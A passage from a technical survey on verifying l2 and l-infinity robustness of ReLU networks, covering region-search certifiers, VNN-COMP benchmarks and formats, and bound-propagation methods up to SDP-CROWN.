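affine pieces of a ReLU network with layer widths $w_1, \dots, w_L$. Each first-layer unit switches at most once along the segment, which makes at most $w_1 + 1$ pieces. On each of those, every second-layer unit switches at most once, and so on. For three layers of 20 units the product is $21^3 = 9{,}261$. The bound applies directly to the segments from the centre of an l2 ball to the points in it. Real paths are probably much shorter. In Gaines and Bi's networks with 5 million regions, getting from any region to any other took at most about 71 crossings. The expensive part of a certificate is therefore ruling out every path, not following one.

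### Twenty hyperplanes at distance 0.1

A small example shows how much the choice between facet distances and hyperplane distances can matter. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 20 units whose hyperplanes are mutually orthogonal, each at l2 distance 0.1 from the input. Let $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and suppose that no decision boundary ends the search early.

To flip $j$ units, an input must move 0.1 in each of $j$ perpendicular directions, a total distance of $0.1\sqrt{j}$. This is 0.245 for $j = 6$ and 0.265 for $j = 7$, so the ball meets only the regions that differ from the starting one in at most six units:

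$$\sum_{j=0}^{6} \binom{20}{j} = 60{,}460.$$

GeoCert visits only these regions because it computes the distance to each facet. FGP tests each hyperplane separately. In every region, all 20 hyperplanes are at distance 0.1 from the input and pass the test, so FGP visits all 1,048,576 regions, about 17 times as many as GeoCert. The farthest region, where all 20 units have flipped, is 0.447 from the input.

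FGP can visit more regions than GeoCert and still finish sooner if it processes each one fast enough. With 25 hyperplanes, it visits 137 times as many regions, so it would easily be faster overall if it processed each region 1,000 times as fast. But the ratio grows quickly with the number of hyperplanes, to about 1,400 for 30 and about 239,000 for 40. This kind of growth may account for some of FGP's timeouts on wider networks.

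The extra regions can also reduce the number of inputs FGP certifies, because FGP can return "unknown" if a decision hyperplane from any of these regions passes within 0.25 of the input.

The same arrangement shows why boxes (l-infinity balls) are harder to search than l2 balls of the same radius. With the input at the origin and hyperplanes $x_i = 0.1$ for 20 of the coordinates, the box of radius 0.25 has corners where all 20 coordinates exceed 0.1, so it meets all 1,048,576 regions. In this example, FGP does as much work for the l2 ball as an exact search would need for the box.

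### Counting regions is itself hard

Knowing the number of regions before starting a search would be useful, but under standard assumptions no efficient method can compute it for every network. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six of their definitions of a region. The class #P contains counting problems such as "how many assignments satisfy this logic formula?", which are at least as hard as asking whether one exists. The binomial sum gives the count directly for a layer in general position, so the hard cases are layers with parallel hyperplanes or unusual intersections.

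With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network's function has more than one linear region is NP-hard. Approximating the number of linear regions to within an exponential factor is also intractable. Stargalla and colleagues show that, for three of the definitions of a linear region, a program can count the regions using polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

Counting the regions that meet an l2 ball is also #P-hard. Every region contains a point whose coordinates have polynomially many digits in the size of the network, so a large enough ball, with a radius of polynomially many digits, meets every region, and counting the regions it meets gives the total. This does not make certification #P-hard, since a verifier can prove an input robust without counting the regions it rules out.

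### Listing millions of regions

Programs that list regions show how many are manageable in practice. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* used a mixed-integer solver on a machine with 40 processors to count all the regions that contain valid images, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers and only 22 hidden units in total. Such networks have at most $2^{22}$ regions, or about 4.2 million.

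Gaines and Bi start from one region and repeatedly cross facets into neighboring regions, solving one linear program per hidden unit to find each region's facets. Their largest complete searches covered about 5 million regions, for networks with 5 inputs and 64 hidden units, and took up to 12 hours on 32 processors. For a network with 8 inputs and a single layer of 128 units, trained on Californian house prices, they stopped after 8 million regions. The binomial sum gives a total of about 1.5 trillion, so they had found about 0.0005% of the regions.

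One layer of 16 units with 5 inputs should always make 6,885 regions, but their reported average is 6,884.87, so some runs found too few, probably because of rounding in the linear programs. Missing one region barely affects a study of geometry, but a verifier that misses a region could miss an adversarial example inside it.

Hyperlyve, the method of Yarbrough and colleagues, is much faster. They use the regions to prove that a control system settles into its resting state, by checking a condition on each region. Hyperlyve uses the same hierarchy of regions as LayerCert, so separate processor cores can search different parent regions without sharing a list of visited regions. For each new region, it solves a linear program to check that the region has an interior, then uses Quickhull to find the region's facets and corners. When several units share a hyperplane, Hyperlyve flips them together,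 which avoids the problem that simultaneous switches cause for searches that discard empty regions.

The times below are in seconds on a 64-core processor without a GPU. RPM is an earlier program that also lists regions by crossing facets.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Hyperlyve | Gaines and Bi | RPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 4.6 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
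| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 8.0 | 1,212 | 350 |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | 940 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

On the largest network, Hyperlyve took about 0.15 milliseconds per region. Listing regions can be faster than using methods that avoid it. On stability problems with 7 to 10 inputs and 24 hidden units, Hyperlyve finished in just over 3 seconds, while a leading branch-and-bound verifier with a GPU had not finished after an hour.

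Hyperlyve works on sets with flat sides, so it cannot search an l2 ball directly. It could list the regions in a box around the ball, and solving a quadratic program for each region would then give the exact l2 distance to the decision boundary. Some regions in the box would not intersect the ball, which fills 16% of its box in five dimensions and 1.6% in eight. This approach looks practical for small controllers, and the same list of regions would work for every input in the box.

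Hyperlyve would fail at the first step on images, because it computes the corners of every region and the set of valid MNIST images is a box with $2^{784}$ corners. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to work better than Quickhull as the number of inputs grows. Hyperlyve's division of work between cores could still carry over to FGP. FGP's yes-or-no search doesn't depend on the order of its queue, so it could process different first-layer regions on different cores.

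### Fewer pieces, but more work on each

Some verifiers divide the input set into pieces that each contain many activation regions. They bound the output on each piece and divide a piece further only if its bound is too loose. The simplest versions halve the range of one input at a time, which can be a poor way to separate the two states of a unit.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs $x$ and $y$ as $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. No matter how many times a program halves the range of $x$, the piece next to $x = 1$ still contains inputs on both sides of the line $y = x$, and the computed upper bound on the output there stays above 1. A single cut along $y = x$ fixes the state of the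 ReLU on each side, which makes the proof immediate.

Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, splits the input region by choosing an unstable unit and using linear bounds on its pre-activation as the cutting hyperplanes. It then rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, and solves linear programs to find the new input ranges. They tested it on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a 16-core processor. DCut needed fewer pieces than ReluVal, a program that halves input ranges, in 93.53% of cases. In one case it proved the property with 17,532 pieces, while ReluVal used 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because solving the linear programs took more time than it saved by reducing the number of pieces.

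DCut handles boxes, not l2 balls. Rotating the coordinates would suit a ball better because a ball stays the same, while a box needs a larger box around it in the new coordinates. After several cuts, however, the remaining piece of the ball would have both flat and curved sides. Finding its range in each direction takes a convex program with a quadratic constraint, which would further increase the computation for each piece.

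## Why verifiers of trained networks concentrated on l-infinity

Fromherz and colleagues justified their focus on l2 by noting that earlier verification work had concentrated on l-infinity and that many of the tools that scaled best did not support l2. Tool support has since improved, but the benchmarks developers use to compare their verifiers still consist mostly of box-shaped input regions. The focus on l-infinity is partly due to the standard techniques losing much more precision on an l2 ball than on a box. File formats, shared benchmarks and applications also contribute.

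### Which tools accept an l2 ball

In their 2019 list of existing provable guarantees, Croce and colleagues cited six works for l-infinity, one for l1 and one for l2. These counts slightly overstate the imbalance, since they note that one of the six could also train networks for other norms.

The table shows which verifiers accepted l2 balls when Fromherz and colleagues published FGP, and is based mostly on their account. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a logical search through cases with a solver for arithmetic.

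| Verifier | Method | l2 ball |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, Marabou | SMT solving | not supported |
| ERAN | over-approximation, with an optional solver | not supported |
| MIPVerify | mixed-integer programming | exact, if the solver accepts quadratic terms |
| GeoCert | search through regions | exact |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN | bound propagation | lower bounds only |

ERAN was very effective in l-infinity, the norm it supported. With its solver switched on, it decided all 100 images for each of six networks at radius 0.01. Its median time was 0.017 seconds on the MNIST network with three layers of 20 units, where MIP had needed 97 seconds in the l2 test. Some of that difference comes from the change of test, since GeoCert, which handles both norms, was about 30 times as fast on the l-infinity test as on the l2 test.

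Today's leading verifiers use bound propagation and can handle an l2 ball. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran four of them on l2 problems. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound over the unstable units. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values. Chiu and colleagues had to add the l2 constraint to the mixed-integer program that generates the cutting planes, because cuts generated without it would have been valid for the surrounding box but ignored the ball.

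Newer work often states the problem for both l2 and l-infinity from the start. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, define verification for any l_p ball and call these two norms the most common choices. Their lower bounds come from β-CROWN, so the bounds probably share its weakness on l2 problems.

### What the competition benchmarks contain

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 23 of the benchmarks. Four of the descriptions name a norm, always l-infinity. Those four benchmarks use vision transformers, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, traffic-sign classifiers with binary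 weights, and image classifiers trained to be certifiable.

The same was true of the earlier editions. All 20 benchmarks in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) returned in 2026, some in revised form. So did all 25 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

Most of the remaining benchmarks use boxes without mentioning a norm, often because a box is the natural way to describe their inputs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. An l2 distance between two such situations would add squared distances to squared angles, so its meaning would depend on the choice of units. A separate range for each input avoids this problem, as it does in a benchmark on worn aircraft components, where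 between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and in one that checks safety over the whole range of a control system's states.

The competition can already accommodate input sets with less convenient shapes than boxes. One benchmark concerns a flying robot and its Lyapunov function $V$, which must keep decreasing as the system settles into its resting state. The benchmark's problems cover rings of the form $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$.

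The rules give developers little reason to work on l2. A tool earns points only on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. A benchmark that requires l2 support would start with few votes. Programming effort is probably a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote the verifier vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in 2026.

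Developers also still have work to do on l-infinity. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, on 60,000 l-infinity problems for the six networks behind the certified-training benchmark, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 2,994 of them.

### Whether the file format can express a ball

Competitors receive each problem in a format called VNN-LIB, which lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A ball of radius 0.25 around the two-pixel image $(0.3, 0.8)$ would need the constraint

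$$(x_1 - 0.3)^2 + (x_2 - 0.8)^2 \le 0.0625.$$

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) says that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB uses a logic for linear arithmetic, which has no products of variables and so cannot express this constraint. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) says that version 1.0 already had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, including multiplication. The disagreement is hard to settle because version 1.0 never had a formal grammar and different tools accepted different variants of it.

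Version 2.0 can clearly express an l2 ball. Its grammar allows the product of any two arithmetic expressions, so a user can multiply each difference by itself and add up the squares. For an MNIST image, the sum has 784 terms. The user must also choose a number type. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the format defines the sum in rounded arithmetic, so the set is only approximately a ball. With real numbers, the ball is exact, but the verifier may then ignore rounding in the network.

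Tools may be unable to process a ball even when it can be written down. All the benchmarks in the 2026 regular track were available in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and tools that met an unfamiliar construct in version 2.0 used version 1.0 instead.

Even before version 2.0, an l2 ball could have been specified by adding a network output that computes the squared distance from $x$ and constraining that output. A benchmark on electrical power grids used the same workaround for trigonometric functions, which the format lacked, by building them into the network and constraining its outputs. But most tools would still start from a range for each input and use the distance only at the end, so they would lose precision much as they would on the surrounding box.

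A claimed adversarial example is also harder to check against an l2 ball than against a box. Since 2026 the competition has required such examples to satisfy the input constraints with no tolerance. A program can check a box without rounding by comparing each coordinate with two limits, but for a ball it has to add hundreds of rounded squares, and the order of addition could determine whether an example very close to the surface counts as inside.

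### Linear constraints describe a box but not a ball

Once a verifier fixes the on-off state of each ReLU, the network contributes only linear constraints. An l-infinity box adds two more per pixel, so SMT and linear-programming tools can solve each case directly, but an l2 ball adds a quadratic constraint that these tools do not accept. In 2024, Marabou's developers still described it as a tool for "arbitrary linear properties", although it also supported some non-linear operations inside the network.

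Many of the 2026 competitors depend on flat sides in another way. CORA and PyRAT represent sets of values as zonotopes, the shapes a box can take after a linear transformation and a shift. nnenum, NNV and n2v use star sets, which in these tools are transformed polyhedra. Neither can represent a round ball exactly.

A linear tool could still handle a ball approximately, using a known construction from convex optimisation that combines the pixel changes in pairs. For the first pair, a new variable $y$ must be at least $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2}$. This condition describes a cone with a circular cross-section. Replacing the circle with a surrounding 32-sided polygon makes the condition linear, with an error of at most 0.5%. The next round combines the new variables in the same way, and the rounds continue until one variable remains. With 784 pixels there are ten rounds, so the errors multiply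 to about 5% of the radius, and the construction uses about 25,000 inequalities.

The resulting set contains the whole ball, so a proof for the set also holds for the ball. These tools can therefore handle l2, but its quadratic constraint makes it slower and less convenient than l-infinity, whose constraints are linear.

### Interval arithmetic starts from a box

Most verifiers first look for stable units, and interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to find them. For a first-layer unit with weight vector $w$, it gives the range

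$$w \cdot x + b \pm \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

This range is exact for a box of half-width $\varepsilon$. For an l2 ball of the same radius the exact range is much smaller,

$$w \cdot x + b \pm \varepsilon \|w\|_2.$$

A unit that averages all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has weights of $1/784$, so its weight vector has l1 norm 1 and l2 norm $1/28$. For an l2 ball of radius $\varepsilon = 0.25$, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.25 on the change in average brightness, but the largest actual change is less than 0.009.

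Using the second formula is a simple fix in the first layer. But the next layer then receives a separate range for each first-layer unit, and together these ranges describe a box. The box includes the point where all the units are at their maximums, even if no input in the ball produces that point.

### What is lost when a box replaces the ball

Bound propagation is more precise than interval arithmetic, but it also relies on a separate range for each unit. It bounds each unstable ReLU by linear functions over that range, which gives a linear lower bound on the score difference, of the kind LayerCert takes from CROWN. The last step, minimising this bound, uses the ball, but the earlier steps are designed for a box.

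Chiu and colleagues illustrate the loss with the function

$$f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

on the l2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. Its minimum is at $x_1 = x_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$, where $f = -\sqrt{2} \approx -1.414$.

Bound propagation starts from the fact that both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1. On that interval, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is never above the straight line $(x + 1)/2$, which joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

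$$f(x) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - 1.$$

On the ball, the right-hand side is smallest at the same point as $f$, where it equals $-0.707 - 1 = -1.707$. The computed bound is therefore too low by 0.293.

That error can prevent the verifier from certifying a robust classification. Suppose one class leads another by $1.5 + f(x)$. The lead never falls below 0.086 in the ball, so the classification is robust, but the verifier computes a lower bound of $-0.207$ and cannot prove it.

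The constant 1 causes the error. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2 = |x|/2$, the constant must be at least $(|x_1| + |x_2|)/2$ everywhere in the set. This expression reaches 1 at the corners of the box but only 0.707 in the ball. The linear bound gives the exact minimum on the box, since its minimum of $-2$ is at the corner $(1, 1)$, where $f$ is also $-2$. Chiu and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that the standard bounds are essentially the best possible for a box if one treats each unit separately, which helps to explain why bound propagation works so well in l-infinity.

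The loss grows with the number of inputs. With $n$ terms and radius $\rho$, the true minimum is $-\sqrt{n}\,\rho$, while the computed bound is

$$-\frac{\sqrt{n} + n}{2}\,\rho.$$

For 784 inputs this is 14.5 times the true value. The constant alone is 28 times as large as necessary, which is consistent with the corners of the box being $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{n}$ is the largest possible factor for a single layer of ReLUs on a ball centred at the origin. They have no such formula for deeper networks, where each layer adds its own error.

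Branch and bound can find the exact minimum in the small example. Splitting on the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives four pieces on which $f$ is linear, and minimising over each piece of the ball gives $-\sqrt{2}$. But the number of pieces can double with every unstable unit.

The loss is severe on trained networks. Chiu and colleagues measured VRA on 200 images per network, with a time limit of about five minutes per image for the methods that use branch and bound. The upper limit in the third column comes from an attack. The last column shows a much simpler method, which bounds how fast the scores can change by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch an l2 distance.

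| Network | l2 radius | Upper limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 41% | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 6% | 47.5% |

The simple product took about a second for an entire large network and beat the leading verifiers on three of the four networks. The comparison favours it, because Chiu and colleagues trained all the networks to have a small product of layer norms. But its certificates were valid, and the leading verifiers missed most of them on the two large networks. These verifiers do better at small radii, where few units are unstable. The next section describes how Chiu and colleagues reduce the loss by computing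 the constant for the ball itself.

### Attacks and the usual threat model

Research on attacks and defences may have led verification towards l-infinity, since a verifier is most useful on networks that somebody has tried to make robust. Croce and colleagues cite l-infinity adversarial training as a notable defence that had withstood new attacks. Networks trained this way became natural test cases for verifiers. The competition's vision transformers, for example, are mainly adversarially trained, and its certified-training networks use l-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

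This evidence is circumstantial because it shows that defenders and verifiers used the same norm, but not which group influenced the other. Developers whose tools worked best on boxes would have chosen these networks anyway. Research on attacks also continued to use l2, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is best known in its l2 version. The loss of precision on a ball is a much better documented cause, and it would have limited verifiers even if every attack had used l2.

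### Whether l2 robustness is worth certifying

Fromherz and colleagues defend l2 as a measure of "imperceptible" changes, citing 2019 work on l2 attacks by Rony and colleagues. But the same l2 radius can cover both visible and invisible changes. On MNIST, a radius of 0.25 spread evenly over all the pixels changes each one by only about two brightness steps, which nobody would notice. The same radius concentrated on a single pixel allows a change of 64 steps, which a person might well notice on a plain background.

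Chiu and colleagues give another reason, which does not depend on distances between images. A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and small changes to the vector can alter the lighting or the shape of an object. A verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one network and prove that the class stays the same for all latent vectors in a ball. Researchers commonly use l2 balls for this, which makes sense when the generator draws its latent vectors from a standard Gaussian, since all vectors at the same l2 distance from the centre are then equally likely. A box would include much less likely vectors in its corners.

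With few latent variables, the corners of the box are not much farther from the center than the surface of the ball is. One competition benchmark has four latent variables, so the corners are only twice as far away. The generator's layers are much wider, however, so bound propagation can still lose precision in them.

The main objection to both norms is that neither measures how visible a change is or reflects what attackers do. If an MNIST image shows a white vertical bar 20 pixels high and 2 wide, moving the bar one pixel to the right switches 20 pixels off and 20 on. A person would hardly notice, but the change has an l-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible, and an l2 norm of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, about 25 times the radius that Fromherz and colleagues tested. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign also moves the image far outside any ball that verifiers can handle, and doesn't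 need to hide the change.

Some of the competition's benchmarks address this objection. The Marabou team's benchmark applies a learned shearing effect to handwritten digits, on the grounds that real-world shifts are of practical interest but less studied than norm-bounded changes. Another covers the images that a camera would record if it moved or turned slightly. The movements allowed are still tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Its designers also enclose the resulting images in a box of pixel ranges, which contains many images that no camera movement would produce.

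A norm-based certificate does not establish safety against realistic attacks, as the objection says. It still has value, because a classifier that changes its answer within a tiny ball around an input is unreliable. The objection also gives no reason to prefer l-infinity to l2, since the shifted bar and the sticker lie outside both kinds of ball.

### Where l2 is the usual norm

The preference for l-infinity applies to programs that verify already trained networks. Researchers who design the classifier and its certificate together more often choose l2. Randomised smoothing usually adds Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction and so leads to an l2 ball. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change, and l2 suits them because it is easy to compute the most a matrix can stretch an l2 distance. Chiu and colleagues list nine works from 2019 to 2023 that train or design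 networks for Lipschitz-based certificates.

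## Tighter l2 bounds without visiting every region

A search through regions has to examine every region that comes close enough to the input. Bound propagation bounds the scores over the whole ball in one calculation, and the amount of computation depends on the size of the network, not on how many regions the ball intersects. The resulting bounds are less precise, but researchers have recovered much of the lost precision, first by splitting the ball into large groups of regions, and more recently by using bounds that fit a ball more closely than a box does.

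### A linear envelope for each unstable unit

A stable unit is already linear on the ball. Suppose an unstable unit has a pre-activation $z$ between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$. Two lines then enclose its output:

$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}(z-\ell), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $a$ from 0 to 1. In Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues give both lines the slope $u/(u-\ell)$. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the slopes differ. CROWN usually sets $a$ to 1 if $u$ is larger than $|\ell|$, and to 0 otherwise.

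To bound the lead of class $c$ over a rival class, both methods work backwards from the output:

1. Write the lead as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative. The result never exceeds the true lead.
3. Substitute the layer's weights, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the input $x$ remains.
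4. Minimise the resulting function $w \cdot x + d$ over the ball. With centre $\hat x$ and radius $\varepsilon$, the minimum is $w \cdot \hat x + d - \varepsilon \|w\|_q$, where $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm.

The ranges $\ell$ and $u$ come from the same procedure, applied to each unit's pre-activation in turn, starting with the first layer.

Fast-Lin's bounds were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming and always within 35%, and it ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and handled a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

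α-CROWN goes one step further and treats every lower slope as a free parameter. *Fast and Complete* (2020) tightens the bounds by following their gradient with respect to these slopes. Because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, the program can stop at any time and still have a sound bound. The slopes also affect the ranges $\ell$ and $u$ of later units. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), optimising the ranges and the final bound together can beat an ordinary linear-programming verifier.

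The slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. On the two-unit network from earlier sections, FGP returned "unknown" at the point $(0.6, 2)$ with l2 radius 0.6. The second unit is stable there, and the lead of class B is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1$. The first unit's pre-activation ranges from $-1$ to $1.4$, so CROWN usually chooses the slope $a = 1$. This gives the lower bound $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, whose minimum over the ball is $-0.142$, so the proof fails. As with FGP, it fails because it applies the formula for the input's own region past that region's edge. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.583 gives 0.195, which is enough to certify the point. The best slope, about 0.085, gives 0.408, which is the exact minimum.

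At the origin, tuning the slope does not help. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients in $g(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2)$, so the calculation uses only the upper lines, which have no free parameter. At radius 0.8, the bound is $-0.154$, although $g$ never falls below 0.2 in the ball. The largest radius this method certifies is $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.732$, compared with 0.5 for the single-region certificate and a true distance of 0.894.

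### Splitting units into on and off

Branch and bound, which MIP solvers also use, closes such gaps. The verifier splits an unstable unit into an "on" branch and an "off" branch. The unit is linear in each branch, so it needs no envelope. At the origin with radius 0.8, splitting the first unit gives $1 - x_2 \ge 0.2$ in one branch and $2 - 2x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.211$ in the other, which completes the proof.

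In a larger network, each branch contains all the activation regions whose patterns agree with the choices made so far, and one bound covers them all. LayerCert's partial patterns group regions similarly, but LayerCert must fix the whole first layer before starting the second, while branch and bound can fix units of any layer in any order. A branch that fixes only a second-layer unit may not be convex, since its boundary is a bent hyperplane.

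Early versions solved a linear program for every branch. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) replaces these programs with multipliers. Suppose a branch requires $z(x) \ge 0$ for some unit, and let $m(x)$ be the lead to bound. For any $\beta \ge 0$, every input in the branch satisfies

$$m(x) \ge m(x) - \beta z(x),$$

so the minimum of the right-hand side over the *whole* ball is a valid bound for the branch. For an "off" branch the sign of the last term changes. Back-substitution can include these terms, and gradient steps then find good values of $\beta$. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how a graphics processor can bound thousands of branches at the same time in this way.

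For the point $(0.6, 2)$, the lead is $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ in the branch where the first unit is on. Setting the multiplier $\beta$ to 0 gives the failed bound of $-0.142$. With $\beta = 1$, the function becomes $x_2 - 1$, which is at least 0.4 on the ball. FGP has no counterpart to this multiplier unless it calls a solver.

The number of branches grows quickly, so it matters which unit is split. A common rule is to split units with a wide range. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example where this rule can pick the worse unit. One unit has the range $[-2, 18]$ and another has the range $[-4, 4]$, with equal weight in the output. The loose bound reaches its minimum at a point where their pre-activations are 8 and 0. There the first unit's upper line is 1 above its ReLU and the second unit's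 line is 2 above, so splitting the narrower unit removes twice as much error. Their program finds the minimising point without extra computation, because a linear function on a box is smallest at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients. On an l2 ball the point would be just as easy to find, since it lies a distance $\varepsilon$ from the centre in the direction $-w$.

Better relaxations cannot make splitting unnecessary. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that cutting planes of the kind that GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cannot make every bound exact, however many are used. In one of its examples, the two outputs $(u_1, u_2)$ of a hidden layer fill a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two spikes that run along the axes as far as $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The rest of the network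 computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is never below 1 on this shape. But any convex set that contains both spikes also contains $(1,1)$, where the function is 0. A method that encloses each layer's outputs in a convex set therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, no matter how many units it treats together. Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that span any fixed number of layers, and show that dividing the input set into convex polytopes restores exact answers. They assume an input set with flat sides, but the difficulty lies in the hidden layers, so using a ball does not remove it.

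### Why semidefinite relaxations suit a ball

Splitting addresses the error from each unit's two states. Bounds for l2 can also have error from enclosing the ball in a box, which can reach a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

A ball works like a shared budget. If one coordinate uses up most of the radius, little is left for the others. The budget is a limit on a sum of squares, which linear constraints cannot express, so a semidefinite relaxation adds variables for the squares. Write a pre-activation as $z_i = p_i - q_i$, where $p_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$ and $q_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_i)$. One of the two is always zero, so $z_i^2 = p_i^2 + q_i^2$. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ stand for the two squares, the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat z$ becomes

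$$\sum_i \left( P_i + Q_i - 2\hat z_i (p_i - q_i) + \hat z_i^2 \right) \le \rho^2,$$

which is linear in the new variables. The relaxation then replaces the exact condition $P_i = p_i^2$ by the weaker $P_i \ge p_i^2$, which is convex. In matrix form, this is a requirement that certain matrices have no negative eigenvalues, which is the meaning of "positive semidefinite".

The usual formulation for a whole network needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of variables. Chiu and colleagues say the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, and they describe such solvers as impractical above 10,000 units. The solver they tested took 0.3 hours per image on a network with 994 units, counting inputs and outputs. With cubic growth, their largest network, which has 65,546 units, would take about ten years per image.

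### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN keeps the backward pass of bound propagation and changes only the constant in each layer's linear bound. For any vectors $c$ and $g$ and any $\lambda > 0$, every $x$ in the l2 ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat x$ satisfies

$$c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge g \cdot x + h(g, \lambda),$$

where

$$h(g,\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|\hat x\|_2^2 - \rho^2\right) - \frac{\|\phi\|_2^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \phi_i = \min(0,\; s_i,\; c_i - s_i), \qquad s_i = g_i + \lambda \hat x_i.$$

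The slopes $g$ come from α-CROWN, and $\lambda$ adds one parameter per layer. A full semidefinite relaxation has about $n^2$ parameters for a layer of $n$ units.

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from the dual of a semidefinite program, but there is also a short direct proof, which uses a multiplier much as β-CROWN does. On the ball, $\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 - \rho^2$ is never positive, so

$$c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - g \cdot x \;\ge\; c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - g \cdot x + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 - \rho^2\right).$$

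The right-hand side is a constant plus one term for each coordinate. For positive $x_i$, the term is a quadratic with linear coefficient $c_i - s_i$. For negative $x_i$, it is a quadratic in $-x_i$ with linear coefficient $s_i$. The smaller of the two minimums is $-\phi_i^2 / (2\lambda)$, and adding these up gives $h$. One parameter is enough because the ball is a single constraint.

Consider again $f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the unit ball around the origin. Ordinary bound propagation gave $f \ge -\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) - 1$, and so a minimum of $-1.707$. With the same slopes, $c_i = -1$ and $g_i = -\tfrac12$, so both entries of $\phi$ are $-\tfrac12$ and

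$$h = -\frac12\left(\lambda + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

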